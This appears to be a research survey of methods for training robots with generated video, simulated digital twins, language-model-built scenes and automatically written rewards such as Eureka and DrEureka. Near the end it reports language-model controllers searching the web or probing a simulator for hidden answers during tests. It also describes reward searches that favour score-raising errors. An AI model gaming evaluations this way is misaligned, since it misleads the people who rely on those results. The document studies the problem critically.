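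Since the prompt determines the appearance, one simulated run can yield several videos. To test whether this helps, Huang and colleagues kept only half the runs. With one video per run, the robot never opened the drawer or the fridge. Success rose to 45% with an average of 1.5 videos per run, and to 65% with two. For pick and place, success rose from 48% to 58% with two videos per run and did not improve with a third.

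Making two videos for each of half the runs yields as many videos as making one for each of all the runs, so comparing the two separates the value of new movements from that of new appearances. The full set of runs gave success rates of 80% on the opening tasks and 68% on pick and place, against 65% and 58% for the half set. New movements therefore seem to add something beyond new appearances, although differences of this size could be chance with 20 attempts at opening and 40 at pick and place. The jump from 0% to 65% on the opening tasks could not be chance, and it suggests that these tasks have a threshold below which the controller has seen too few different handles to find a new one.

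### What other generators take as input

Other video generators follow the same principle but differ in what they hold fixed.

| Generator | Inputs that fix shape and motion | Inputs that set appearance |
|---|---|---|
| RoboRender | Depth, cut-out video of the robot | Text |
| Cosmos-Transfer2.5 | Any mix of depth, edges, object masks and blurred video | Text |
| RoboTransfer | Depth, surface normals | Pictures of the background and of each object |
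| GigaWorld-0 | Depth, surface normals | Text |

Surface normals record which way each part of a surface faces, adding detail that a depth map shows only faintly. Edges are easy to extract from any video, but they are flat outlines that don't show distance. Blurred video preserves rough colours as well as positions, which limits how much the generator can change a scene. Reference pictures give closer control than words, but someone has to collect them first.

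*World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on Cosmos-Transfer2.5, describes a robot test that combines two of these inputs, edges for the whole image and blur for the robot only. This combination kept the robot's appearance stable while allowing the kitchen to change. The researchers recorded 100 real demonstrations of a two-armed robot putting an apple in a bowl and made five repainted versions of each. The resulting controller succeeded in 24 of 30 attempts across ten settings, nine of which had new objects, tablecloths, lighting or furniture. A controller trained with ordinary image changes, such as brightness and blur, succeeded in 5 attempts, and one trained on the original recordings alone succeeded in 1.

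RoboTransfer reports a similar test, in which one robot arm passed a spoon to another, which put it in a cup. When both the objects and the surroundings were new, the success rate rose from 13.3% to 46.7% with an equal mix of real and generated data, and to 40% with generated data only. The two tests show that repainting helps a robot cope with unfamiliar surroundings. They do not show whether it closes the sim-to-real gap, because the motion in both came from real demonstrations.

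*GigaWorld-0* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a generator that repaints both real and simulated video. The paper reports no success rates and refers to a companion paper on the controller. A second model in the same family changes the viewpoint as if the robot's base stood somewhere else. The old commands then no longer fit, because the same cup is at a different distance from the base, but the new ones can be calculated exactly from geometry. If P_t is the gripper's position and orientation relative to the old base, and A and B describe where the old and new bases stand in the room, the new value is K_t = B⁻¹ A P_t. The gripper follows the same path through the room, and a simulator redraws the arm to match.

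### Real data behind a "zero-shot" result

Huang and colleagues call their result zero-shot, which fits the usual definition because they did not fine-tune the controller on any real recordings of the eight tasks. But both the video generator and the controller had already been trained on a great deal of real robot data. The generator's training data included about 130,000 real clips, some of which show robots opening and closing things. Almost half of those clips came from the DROID dataset. Six of the eight tasks used a Franka arm with cameras arranged as in DROID, so the generator had been trained on footage of that robot at work. Physical Intelligence, the company that developed the controller, π0.5, had trained it on demonstrations from many real robots before it was fine-tuned on simulation.

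All three controllers in the main comparison started from the same π0.5, so its pretraining cannot explain why RoboRender did better than domain randomization. It may well explain part of the 71%, and a controller without that pretraining might have done far worse with the same videos. Only RoboRender benefited from the real clips, so the main comparison is between simulation alone and simulation plus a large amount of real robot video. DROID and AgiBot-World also contain motor commands, so one could train the controller on them directly, but Huang and colleagues do not report such a test.

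The generator was trained without clips of the mobile robot or the small arm used for the markers, so it had only the simulator's cut-out to work from. The robots still succeeded in 70% of attempts, which is some evidence that the generator does more than reproduce familiar footage, although each robot was tested on only one task, with ten attempts. If this holds more widely, developers could collect real data once and use it for many robots and tasks. GraspGAN's unlabelled images, by comparison, came from the same kind of robot and bin that it was meant to help with.

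### Contact physics stays as it was

Like any generator that repaints simulator output, RoboRender does not correct the simulator's errors in movement. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, especially for soft objects. Their eight tasks involve only fairly solid objects, a fridge door and a drawer. About a fifth of the generator's real training clips show robots folding or deforming things, so it has learned something about how moving cloth looks, but its output must still follow the simulator's depth video of the cloth.

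Making more videos from a run does not fix a grasp that would slip in reality, because every video contains the same grasp. The problem is clearest in tasks that need precise contact. In ARSTAG's exploratory trials, stacking small blocks and inserting screws remained difficult. The researchers name differences between simulation and reality as one possible cause, along with the tight alignment required and the shape of the gripper.

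## How can a generated video train a robot when it records no motor commands?

RoboRender can repaint only movements that its planner has already carried out in a simulator. A video model can start from a photograph of a robot beside a jug and a request to water a plant, and produce footage of the robot doing so, even if nobody has planned or simulated that motion. But the footage does not include the motor commands that a controller needs to learn by imitation.

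Developers have tried three methods. One infers the motor commands from the footage. Another rebuilds the scene in a physics simulator, where a controller can practise. The third takes only the object's path from the video and has a simulated arm move the object along it. The choice of method matters most when the video shows something impossible.

### DreamGen infers the commands

DreamGen, which NVIDIA presented in May 2025 (Jang, Ye and colleagues, *DREAMGEN*), works in four steps. The first is to fine-tune a general video model on recordings of the target robot under remote control, so that the model learns how the robot's arms bend and how far they reach. For most experiments, the researchers used Wan2.1, the open model that RoboRender also builds on. They trained only a small set of added parameters so that the model would keep most of what it had learned from internet video. The recordings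 of their humanoid show it only picking things up and putting them down, so any knowledge of pouring has to come from the internet.

In the second step, the model receives a first frame and a written instruction and generates the rest of the video. A person has to photograph each first frame and move the objects between shots, but this is much less work than steering the robot through the whole task.

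In the third step, an inverse dynamics model infers the missing commands from pairs of frames. This is easier than controlling a robot, because the frames already show the outcome and the model only has to infer how the robot got there. It learns from the same remote-control recordings as the video model, where the true commands are known. Jang and colleagues withhold the instruction and the joint readings from the inverse dynamics model, so that it learns only how the robot moves.

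The model labels the video using a sliding window. At frame t, it predicts the actions from â_t to â_{t+H}, where H is the length of the window. It then moves forward one frame and predicts â_{t+1} to â_{t+1+H}, and so on to the end of the video. Neighbouring predictions overlap almost completely because the controller has to learn to output a run of upcoming commands from each image, so every frame needs its own run of predicted actions.

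Latent actions, which DreamDojo also uses, are the alternative. One half of a neural network compares the current frame with the frame one second later and compresses the difference into a short code, the latent action. The other half reconstructs the later frame from the current frame and the code, so the code must capture what changed. Training this network requires no motor commands. Jang and colleagues trained it on 5,721 hours of video, about 2,250 of which show people instead of robots. However, a latent action does not specify how far to turn a joint, so a controller still needs some real commands to connect the codes to its motors. The two kinds of label worked about equally well in simulated tests that mixed generated and original data. The researchers chose the inverse dynamics model for the remaining experiments because it also lets a controller learn from generated data alone.

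Finally, the controller trains on the generated images, the instruction and the inferred commands. The videos also lack joint readings, so the researchers set those inputs to zero.

### How much the generated demonstrations helped

Jang and colleagues first tested tasks with a small set of real demonstrations, usually 10 to 13 per task. They trained NVIDIA's GR00T N1 controller on this small set alone, on the small set plus generated demonstrations, and on the full set of real demonstrations, which was four to ten times as large for most tasks.

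| Robot | Tasks | Few real | Few real plus generated | Full real set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR1 humanoid | Hammering, wiping, folding, stacking bowls | 37% | 46.4% | 69% |
| Franka arm | Pick and place, stacking cubes, scooping sweets | 23% | 37% | 57% |
| SO-100, a low-cost arm | Picking up strawberries, tic-tac-toe | 21% | 45.5% | 38% |

On the humanoid and the Franka arm, adding generated data recovered well under half of the performance lost by training on a few real demonstrations instead of the full set. The SO-100 did better with generated data than with all the real data, but only because of tic-tac-toe, where its score rose from 25% to 65%. With ten attempts per task, individual results like this are unreliable. Although scores rose on average, a different type of controller's hammering score fell from 35% to 15%.

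The researchers could run far more attempts in RoboCasa, a simulated benchmark with 24 kitchen tasks. They generated 10,000 demonstrations per task, or 240,000 in total. A controller trained only on these succeeded in 20.6% of attempts. Training on 30 original demonstrations per task gave a success rate of 17.4%, and training on 100 gave 32.1%. By this measure, 10,000 generated demonstrations were as useful as between 30 and 100 original ones. The video model had also learned from 1,200 human demonstrations, so the method still needed some human data.

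Success rates varied widely between tasks. With generated data alone, the controller closed a drawer in 82% of attempts but averaged under 5% success on the eight pick-and-place tasks, which depend on a precise grasp. Generated data was more useful as a supplement, raising success from 49.6% to 57.6% when added to 300 original demonstrations per task.

Success grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of generated demonstrations, so each equal gain requires several times as much data as the one before. Generating the full set took 54 hours on 1,500 graphics processors, or about 20 minutes of processor time per demonstration.

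### New behaviours and partial credit

In a more ambitious test, Jang and colleagues tried to teach the humanoid behaviours that nobody had demonstrated to it. They fine-tuned the video model on 2,884 pick-and-place recordings from a single laboratory, then used it to generate videos of 14 other behaviours, such as opening a microwave, ironing a shirt and hitting a tambourine. They trained the controller on 50 generated demonstrations of each behaviour. Its average score was 43.2%, compared with 11.2% for a controller trained only on the pick-and-place recordings.

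These scores include partial credit, which is why the comparison controller did not score zero. In the pouring task, for example, picking up the bottle earns half a point and pouring earns a full point. The comparison controller could already pick up a bottle, and it scored 40% on pouring and 50% on watering flowers. A robot that picked up the bottle every time but never tipped it would also score 50%. None of the comparison controller's 14 scores is above 50%, so it may not have completed any new behaviour.

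The DreamGen controller's 43.2% is likewise an average that includes partial credit, not the share of attempts it completed. It scored above 50% on six of the 14 tasks, including 90% for pressing a keyboard and 95% for watering flowers, so it must have completed some attempts at each of those six. On the other eight, the averages don't show whether it completed any attempts. For example, three half-completed attempts out of ten would produce its 15% score for lighting a candle.

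The researchers also photographed ten places where the robot had never worked and used the photos as first frames for generated videos. On 13 tasks in new surroundings, about half of which also required new behaviours, the score rose from 0% for the comparison controller to 28.5%. This is stronger evidence that the generated videos taught the robot something, although the score includes partial credit for unfinished attempts.

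### Which video model makes the best demonstrations?

Evaluating a video model by training a controller on its videos takes a lot of resources, so Jang and colleagues built DreamGen Bench, which scores the videos directly. A vision-language model judges whether the robot in the video carries out the instruction. For physics, the benchmark averages the scores of two automatic judges, one of them trained on people's ratings of physical plausibility.

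The researchers tested four video models, each with and without fine-tuning on the robot. They then trained a separate controller for each version on 7,000 demonstrations it had generated. Versions with higher benchmark scores tended to produce better controllers on RoboCasa. But on the RoboCasa videos, the versions without fine-tuning scored between 0 and 14 out of 100 on the benchmark, while the fine-tuned ones scored between 57 and 70. A gap this wide can produce a correlation even if the benchmark is poor at ranking good models against each other, which is what a developer would need it to do.

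A later test casts doubt on automatic scores of physical plausibility. *Dream.exe* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) generated videos for 101 simulated kitchen tasks, tracked the gripper and the object in each, and converted the motion into commands for a robot in MuJoCo, without training a controller. The most successful video model, SeedDance 2.0, completed only 16.5% of the tasks. Across eleven versions of eight models, the plausibility score had almost no correlation with success (r = −0.03). LTX 2.3 had the highest plausibility score and the lowest success rate.

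Zhao and colleagues also had four people rate the videos. They write that the human ratings confirm this pattern, but their published averages suggest otherwise. Across the same eleven versions, human ratings of plausibility correlate with success at about 0.64, and LTX 2.3 comes last on both. The automatic judges may therefore be the problem, and plausibility may still be a useful guide. This matters for DreamGen Bench, which relies on automatic judges for its physics score. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that these judges sometimes hallucinate.

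Recovering the motion is also difficult, even from an accurate video. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the generated videos with footage of recorded robot runs, their method completed only 60.4% of the tasks. It completed 98.1% when given the simulator's exact depth instead of an estimate. Some of the failures with generated videos must therefore come from errors in estimating depth rather than from the videos.

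### PhysWorld rebuilds the scene and practises in it

The second remedy uses the video to set up a problem for a physics simulator. *Robot Learning from a Physical World Model* (Mao, He and colleagues, 2025) presents PhysWorld, a system that needs no recordings of the robot, only an instruction and a single picture from a camera that also measures depth. Google's Veo 3 generates a video from the picture, showing a hand or a robot doing the task.

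PhysWorld then has to turn flat frames into solid objects. A model estimates the depth of every frame, but not in real units. The system has one real measurement, the depth D₀ of the starting picture. It finds the scale α and shift β that make α·D′₀ + β as close as possible to D₀, where D′₀ is the model's estimate for that picture, and applies the same scale and shift to all the other frames.

An image-to-3D generator builds each object from its cut-out picture, including the side hidden from the camera. Another model fills in the background behind the objects. A vision-language model suggests a typical mass and friction for each kind of object. Finally, the program aligns the scene with gravity and lifts any object that has sunk into the table. The result is a digital twin, a simulated copy of a real scene in which objects can fall, slide and collide.

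The robot learns to reproduce the motion of the object in the video and ignores the hand that moves it. Generated hands often change shape or bend in impossible ways, while a generated book usually keeps its shape. In tests on a real robot, the robot put a book on a shelf in 90% of attempts when it followed the book's motion and in 30% when it followed the hand's. It put a shoe in a box in 80% of attempts when it followed the shoe and in 10% when it followed the hand.

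Ordinary software proposes a grasp and plans a path for the arm. A controller then uses reinforcement learning in the simulator to learn small corrections to this plan. The command at each moment is a_t = a_t^base + π(o_t), where a_t^base is the planner's command and π(o_t) is the correction. The main reward grows as the simulated object gets closer to the position and angle it has in the video at that moment. The controller is also penalized for letting the gripper drift away from the object and for attempting movements the arm cannot make. If a poor grasp lets the shoe slip off the path it follows in the video, the reward falls, and the controller learns to adjust the grip.

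Mao and colleagues tested each method on a real robot, with ten attempts at each of ten tasks, including wiping a whiteboard, pouring sweets from a spoon and sweeping up paper scraps. PhysWorld succeeded in 82% of attempts, and RIGVid, the best of three competing methods, in 67%. Like PhysWorld, RIGVid tracks the object through the video and uses a grasping program and a planner, but it does not practise in a simulator, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of that practice. With 100 attempts per method, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

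The types of failure fit this explanation. Failed grasps fell from 18% of attempts with RIGVid to 3% with PhysWorld, and tracking failures fell from 5% to none. However, 7% of attempts with PhysWorld failed because it had rebuilt the scene incorrectly, usually in places the camera could not see.

RIGVid's results vary a great deal, however. *Grounded-Dreamer* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested it on seven different tasks and reported an average success rate of only about 8%, which the paper attributes to errors in reading the hand's position and small shifts in the camera's viewpoint. PhysWorld avoids copying the hand, but it also depends on a clean video. Mao and colleagues could reliably recover the object's motion from 70% of Veo 3's videos and 36% of those from Tesseract, which was fine-tuned on robot data, but from only 4% and 2% of those from two smaller open models.

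### V-Dreamer uses the video as a motion plan

The third remedy is to build the simulated scene first. *V-Dreamer* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts with a written instruction, from which a language model and 3D generators build a tabletop scene. The simulator runs briefly until the objects settle, and a picture of the scene becomes the first frame of the video. An image editor can change the materials or add patterns for variety. The video generator, Wan2.2, then generates a video of how the task might be done. Its prompt rules out camera movement, changes in object shape and flickering backgrounds, any of which would spoil the next step.

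V-Dreamer tracks points on the target object through the video, estimates their depth, and uses both to construct the object's path through space. A separate program chooses a grasp. The path is then turned into arm movements using inverse kinematics, the standard method for calculating which joint angles put a gripper in a given place. A simulated robot carries out these movements, and the controller trains on the simulated run, which includes exact motor commands, rather than on the video. A workstation with eight graphics processors produces about 600 of these demonstrations an hour.

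He and colleagues trained controllers to pick up an object and put it on or in another, using 40 different objects of each kind and 20 table settings. They then tested the controllers in simulation on ten mugs that were not in the training data. Success at this basic task rose from about 3% with 500 demonstrations to 26% with 1,000 and 37% with 2,500. They did not compare V-Dreamer with another complete system, or with demonstrations from an ordinary motion planner in the same scenes, so the results do not show that the video contributes anything a planner could not.

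The controller tested on a real arm had learned from only one generated demonstration, with a block and a bowl. It succeeded in 50% of attempts with extra clutter on the table, 20% with new objects such as a mango or a roll of tape, and 15% when the objects started in different places. It never succeeded with the camera covered, which He and colleagues take as evidence that it was reacting to what it saw instead of replaying a fixed movement. The low score for moved objects suggests that it could not adapt much.

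### When the video breaks physics

*WorldPhy* (2026), a test of physical plausibility, includes examples of mistakes video models make with robots, such as an object that rises while the gripper is empty, one that moves before the robot touches it, and one that keeps following the gripper after being released. The three remedies handle such errors differently.

| | DreamGen | PhysWorld | V-Dreamer |
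|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the motor commands | Inferred from the video | Planner, corrected by practice in the simulator | Object's path from the video, converted to arm movements |
| What the controller learns from | Generated images | Positions in the simulator | Simulated run |
| Recordings of the robot | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Mug rises without a grip | The controller learns to miss the mug | The planner and practice supply a real grip | A separate program supplies a real grip |
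| Mug jumps across the table | The commands no longer explain its motion | Tracking fails, or the arm cannot follow and earns little reward | The simulated arm fails to reproduce the motion |

Suppose the gripper in a generated video closes two centimetres to the left of a mug, and the mug rises anyway. Even if DreamGen's inverse dynamics model labels the arm's movement with the right commands, a controller trained on the video learns to close its gripper beside the mug. When Jang and colleagues replayed inferred commands in a simulator, they found that most of the problems came from the videos, not the labels.

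Errors in the arm itself are easier to detect because they can make the inferred commands jerky or push them beyond the robot's limits. *EVA* (2026) trains the video generator with a reward for videos whose inferred commands are smooth and stay within the limits on speed and acceleration. These rewards alone would not rule out the missed mug, because a robot can move smoothly while closing its gripper on empty air. Other systems test the inferred commands before training on them. Grounded-Dreamer, for example, replays them in a rebuilt scene and keeps only the runs that complete the task.

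PhysWorld and V-Dreamer avoid the missed mug because they take only the mug's path from the video and work out the grip themselves. If the path is slightly wrong, PhysWorld can correct the arm's movement through practice, while V-Dreamer cannot. V-Dreamer's simulator shows that an attempt has failed, but V-Dreamer lists automatic filtering of bad trajectories as future work, so poor demonstrations can still get into the training data.

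Using a simulator, however, reintroduces the limits of simulation. In PhysWorld, a language model guesses mass and friction from the type of object, which doesn't distinguish a full mug from an empty one. V-Dreamer handles only rigid objects on a table. DreamGen has neither restriction, and some of its gains came from tasks that are hard to simulate. With generated demonstrations, the humanoid's score rose from 27% to 37% for folding and from 37% to 49% for wiping up a spill. For work with cloth and liquids, generated video may be more useful than a simulator that cannot represent the material, even if the video's physics is unreliable.

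Newer models generate the video and the commands together to avoid a separate labelling step. *VAG* (2026) argues that errors accumulate in a two-stage process. Generating both at once can make the commands fit the video more closely, but it does not guarantee that the mug in the video obeys the laws of physics.

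## Can language models build the training worlds and write the rewards?

V-Dreamer's language model sets up a tabletop with a few rigid objects. Other systems use language models to furnish whole houses, or to rebuild thousands of recorded scenes in a simulator. Language models can also write the code for the reward function in reinforcement learning. Most later work on this builds on Eureka, in which the language model uses the results of training to revise its code. Scene builders usually check whether a room looks right and obeys physics, but not whether a robot learned anything in it.

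### Furnishing a house from a description

*SceneSmith* (Pfaff, Cohn and colleagues, 2026) turns a description such as "A bedroom with a bed and a wardrobe" into a room that a physics simulator can load. It first lays out the walls, doors and windows, then adds furniture, then things mounted on walls and ceilings, and finally small objects that a robot might pick up.

Each stage uses three agents, all vision-language models with their own tools. The designer places and moves objects. The critic can look at the scene and check for collisions, and it returns scores and written comments, but it cannot change anything. The orchestrator decides whether to ask for another revision or move on, and goes back to an earlier version if the critic's scores fall. Pfaff and colleagues separated the roles because a designer may overlook errors in its own proposal.

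The system makes most objects on demand. An image generator draws the object, a second model cuts it out of the picture, a third turns it into a 3D shape, and a vision-language model estimates its mass and friction. Cupboards and drawers come from an existing library, because the researchers found that text-to-3D models do not yet reliably produce working joints. Ordinary software then pushes overlapping objects apart and runs the simulator under gravity until everything settles.

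Pfaff and colleagues tested SceneSmith on 210 descriptions. In Tomorrow's World Today, Pfaff gives a total of more than 1,300 generated scenes. SceneSmith's rooms held 71 objects on average, compared with 11 to 23 for earlier systems. Only 1.2% of objects collided, versus 3% to 29%, and 95.6% stayed in place when the simulation started, versus 8% to 61%. The settling step must account for some of this stability, since objects that have come to rest under gravity tend to stay put. When 205 people compared scenes side by side, they found SceneSmith's more realistic than those of the earlier systems 92.2% of the time.

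Viewers had almost no preference between the full system and a version without the critic. They chose the full system 51.8% of the time for realism and 47.5% of the time for matching the description, which is indistinguishable from an even split. The version without the critic cost 70% less, but its rooms had 24% fewer objects. Removing the checks on individual objects, or the agents' ability to see the scene, hurt realism more. *Scene-Designer* (2026) shows examples in which a critic helps, but that critic was trained for the job and rejects poor edits before the designer carries them out.

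A room that people prefer may not be useful for a robot, and the robot experiments were much smaller. Pfaff and colleagues ran a simple pick-and-place program and a deliberately worsened version of it in 100 generated scenes. The normal version succeeded in 16% of scenes and the worse one in 12%. They take this as evidence that the scenes can be used to distinguish good controllers from bad ones, but a difference of four scenes could easily be chance.

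An automatic judge decided whether each task was complete, and it agreed with a human check in 299 of 300 cases. But a judge that always answered "not done" would have been right about 91% of the time, because the robot had not yet started in a third of the cases and had failed in most of the others.

Pfaff and colleagues describe a robot moving an apple to a cutting board in a generated room. They present this only as an example of a controller, trained mainly on real data, that worked in such a room, but Tomorrow's World Today reports that the robot did it perfectly and that this proved how closely the rooms match real ones. The paper's experiments test robots in the rooms without training any there, so they don't show whether a controller would learn more in a crowded SceneSmith kitchen than in a plain one.

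### Copying a real scene and varying it

*SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026), which NVIDIA and several universities presented in June, does train controllers in its scenes. It starts with an ordinary video of a table. The system estimates depth and cuts out one object at a time, filling in the background behind each before moving to the next. It then builds a solid shape for each object, places it in the scene, and adds joints to drawers and cabinets. As in SceneSmith, a vision-language model supplies mass and friction. The work takes about five minutes per object, and three more minutes of manual adjustment make the shapes and positions more accurate.

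The resulting digital twin is only one scene, so SimFoundry adds variety by generating digital cousins, which differ from the original but preserve what a robot can do there. An object cousin might replace a mug with one that has a different shape or handle. A scene cousin rearranges the objects, for example by moving one from beside a basket into it, and can add clutter. A task cousin keeps the objects but gives the robot a new task, with goal conditions that the simulator uses to check the outcome.

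Training on the twin was enough for some tasks. A two-armed robot trained only in simulation put a pot on a stove in 99% of real attempts. According to the paper's abstract, object, scene and task cousins brought further average gains of 17%, 21% and 40% on real robots. The main text does not fully support this. It reports a real-world gain of 50 percentage points from object cousins with unfamiliar pots, but its gains for task cousins, 60 points for throwing away trash and 40 for storing a marker, come from simulation.

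In a broader test, Ranawaka and colleagues rebuilt a cluttered scene, had a vision-language model propose tasks in it, and generated demonstrations for 13 of them. They used the demonstrations to fine-tune a version of π0.5 already trained on real robot data, then tested it on those 13 tasks and seven others.

| Tasks | Tested in | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 in the generated data | Simulation | 30% | 61% |
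| 13 in the generated data | Real world | 28% | 46% |
| 7 not in the generated data | Simulation | 37% | 33% |
| 7 not in the generated data | Real world | 26% | 26% |

The generated data helped only with the tasks it covered. A second controller, fine-tuned from a more general version of π0.5, did only slightly better, reaching 29% on the seven new tasks in the real world. The vision-language model therefore has to propose the right tasks, because the controller will not learn others incidentally.

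The researchers also used the scenes to test existing controllers. The controllers' success rates in simulation and in reality had an average correlation of 0.911. A later section discusses what such a correlation can show.

### Converting recordings in bulk

Robotics laboratories have already recorded many thousands of demonstrations, so another option is to rebuild those in simulation. *Agentic Real2Sim* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) converts a recording into a MuJoCo scene in which the simulated robot repeats the original movement. One agent finds and reconstructs the objects, another infers their material and mass, and a third lines up the robot, the cameras and the ground. Even a small error in an object's position can make the gripper miss, so a fourth agent tries small shifts in that position until the grasp works.

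The system converted 242 of 500 randomly selected recordings (48.4%). The standard was fairly lenient, since three vision-language models each graded up to five versions of an episode and a score of 8 out of 10 from any one model was enough. In the 349 episodes where the researchers could measure the error, including some failures, the simulated object was on average 107 millimetres from its recorded path, more than the width of most mugs.

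The choice of language model made little difference. Four models converted between 37 and 48 of the same 100 recordings. The open-weight Gemma 4 31B converted the most, for a total of $2.62, while GPT-5.4 converted 43 at about 31 times the cost. Chen and colleagues say this is because the language model makes only narrow decisions, such as which frame to use, and leaves shapes and physics to specialised programs. Since every model failed on more than half of the recordings, a more capable one would probably not help much. Common failures included incomplete objects, wrong starting positions, and objects that the gripper nudged instead of lifting.

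Even when the shapes are right, developers still have to choose a method for solving the physics equations, set up the contact model and tune its parameters (*RoboSimStudio*, 2026). The paper's software lets people and coding agents do this together.

The largest collection of this kind is RoboUniverse-10K (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), with 10,807 simulated tasks. Einsia AI (2026), a company in Singapore, announced it in a press release on 25 November 2026. Many of the researchers behind the paper work there, so the figures are the developers' own. *RoboUniverse-10K* used a coding agent to turn each robot video into an instruction, a scene, a program that completes the task, and a verifier that decides whether an attempt succeeded. A second agent compares the result with the video and looks for cases where the verifier is wrong. Experts checked the 500 tasks set aside for testing.

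The controller in these tasks is unusual because it is a language model that looks at camera images and writes code to move robot arms. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a smaller open model, on about 17,000 example runs from GPT-6 Astra, which already completes about half of the test tasks. Fine-tuning raised the smaller model's success rate from 0.8% to 21.2%. It succeeded on 40.5% of the one-arm tasks but only 8.3% of the two-arm tasks.

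It is hard to say how much of this gain comes from the simulated worlds, because the smaller model was also copying a much stronger one. The press release calls the 500 test tasks an "independent benchmark", but they come from the same pipeline as the training tasks. The fine-tuned model also completed tasks in three other simulated benchmarks, but the developers report individual successes there, not success rates. The only evidence from a real robot is one task, drawing the company's logo on a whiteboard. This is weak evidence of skill at grasping, which weaker models lacked most.

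### How Eureka writes a reward

A simulated world gives a robot somewhere to practise, but reinforcement learning also needs a reward. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) automates the trial and error of designing one. It cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement-learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards this way, and 89% said the results were suboptimal.

Developers give Eureka a description of the task, the part of the simulator's code that lists the available variables, and a scoring function, F. The score measures the goal itself, such as whether a drawer is open, and often gives no credit for partial progress. The language model writes a reward function, R, that gives credit for partial progress.

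In each round, GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions. Eureka trains a separate controller in simulation with each one and scores the controllers using F. It then returns the best reward function to GPT-4, along with its score and a record of how each part of the reward changed during training. GPT-4 uses this to write 16 new versions. A search lasts five rounds, and the researchers ran five searches per task, for a total of 400 training runs per task. Eureka looks for the reward function R that maximises F(A_M(R)), where A_M(R) is the controller trained in simulator M with reward R.

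Ma and colleagues tried this on 29 simulated tasks and compared the results with those from reward functions written by the experts who designed the tasks. According to the abstract, Eureka outperformed the experts on 83% of tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, because according to the main text Eureka matched or exceeded the experts on all nine tasks in one set and 15 of 20 in the other, or 24 of 29 in total.

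Eureka could also improve a reward that a person had written. In a task with a kettle and a bucket, the success rate rose from 11% with the human reward to 91% after one round of revision. Ma and colleagues suggest that people generally know which variables matter but are worse at combining them into a reward.

### A reward before and after revision

In one of the paper's examples, a simulated hand has to turn an object to a target orientation. Here δ is the remaining error in orientation, and ω is how fast the object is spinning.

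| Round | Reward function | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | R = exp(−20δ) | 9.29 |
| 2 | R = exp(−20δ) − p, where p = exp(−10(ω − 5)) if ω is above 5, and otherwise 0 | 10.43 |

The first version of the reward gives up to one point for matching the target. The training record showed that this part had levelled off at about 0.3 while the score was still rising. GPT-4 described the existing reward as mostly adequate and suggested an extra penalty for spinning too fast, to make the movement more stable.

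However, the minus sign inside the exponential makes the penalty shrink as speed increases. At a speed of 5.01, which is slightly too fast, the penalty is about 0.90 and cancels nearly all of the reward. It drops to 0.007 at 5.5 and is practically zero at 6, so the object loses almost no points for spinning much too fast.

The score went up anyway, so the revision counted as an improvement. Perhaps the narrow penalty discouraged the controller from speeding up in the first place, or the second training run went better by chance. One pair of scores isn't enough to tell which. Eureka selects rewards by their results and never checks whether the code matches GPT-4's explanation of it.

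### What a score can correct

In a one-way chain, later steps cannot correct an early mistake. If SceneSmith's vision-language model gives an iron pan the mass of a plate, the model gets no feedback when a robot trained with the pan grips too loosely. Eureka's language model, by contrast, receives the results of training. Code with a bug fails to run, and a reward that teaches the wrong behaviour usually leads to a low score, so the next round starts from better code.

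Ma and colleagues tested whether this feedback helped. Writing 32 reward functions at once gave worse results than writing 16 and then revising the best one 16 times. When GPT-4 received only the scores, without the record for each part of the reward, average performance on one set of tasks fell by 28.6%.

But this kind of feedback corrects only errors that lower the score. The search favours errors that raise it, and the more reward functions it tries, the more likely it is to find one that scores higher because of such an error.

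| Error | What might happen with a drawer | Effect on the search |
|---|---|---|
| The reward does not lead to the goal | The controller earns points for holding the handle and never pulls. | The drawer stays shut, so the score is low and the language model revises the reward. |
| The score does not capture the goal | The score counts any moment when the drawer is open, so the controller jerks it open and lets it slam shut. | The score is high, and the search keeps the reward. |
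| The simulator's physics is wrong | The gripper sinks into the front of the drawer and drags it open without a grip. | The score is high, and the problem appears only on a real robot. |

One of Eureka's published rewards, for opening a drawer, is R = 1/(1 + 20d) + exp(−20(l + r)) + exp(20x), where d is the distance from the gripper to the handle, l and r are the distances from its two fingers to the handle, and x is how far the drawer is open. The first two terms reward a good grip and are worth at most one point each. If x is in metres, opening the drawer by 30 centimetres earns about 403 points from the third term. A robot that ignored the handle and hooked the drawer open from the side would lose at most two points.

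Ma and colleagues do not say that this happened, and by their score the reward did far better than an expert's. But the score did not depend on how the robot opened the drawer, and a robot that pried kitchen drawers open from the side could damage them.

When the researchers trained a simulated humanoid to run, they did find a gap between its score and the behavior people wanted. They replaced the automatic feedback with a person's written comments on how the robot was moving. The new controller ran a little more slowly but had a steadier, safer-looking gait, and most of the 20 people who compared videos preferred it to the controller trained with Eureka's best reward.

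A language model used as a controller can also look for shortcuts. In RoboUniverse-10K's tests, seven weaker models searched the web for solutions or probed the simulator for hidden information in 11.4% of their attempts, compared with 0.1% for the four strongest models. Liu and colleagues had hidden object positions and the verifier from the models, and none of the searches or probes uncovered them.

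### From simulation to a real robot

All of Eureka's results came from simulation. In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) put a controller trained with a Eureka reward on a real robot dog, and it did not walk at all. They explain that a simulated robot can often raise its score by straining its motors or moving unnaturally, so Eureka's search tends not to select rewards that discourage this.

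DrEureka makes two changes. First, it prompts the language model to include terms for safety and smooth movement in the reward. Second, the language model chooses the settings for domain randomization. To set limits for those choices, DrEureka takes the first trained controller and varies one physical property at a time, such as friction, to find the range in which the robot can still do the task. GPT-4 then chooses which properties to randomize and how widely within those ranges. It proposes 16 combinations, and DrEureka trains a controller in simulation with each.

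| Training setup | Average speed on the real robot |
|---|---|
| Eureka reward, no randomization | 0 m/s |
| Reward and randomization designed by people | 1.32 m/s |
| DrEureka reward, no randomization | 1.21 m/s |
| DrEureka reward, human randomization | 1.35 m/s |
| DrEureka, average of 16 controllers | 1.66 m/s |
| DrEureka, best of 16 controllers | 1.83 m/s |

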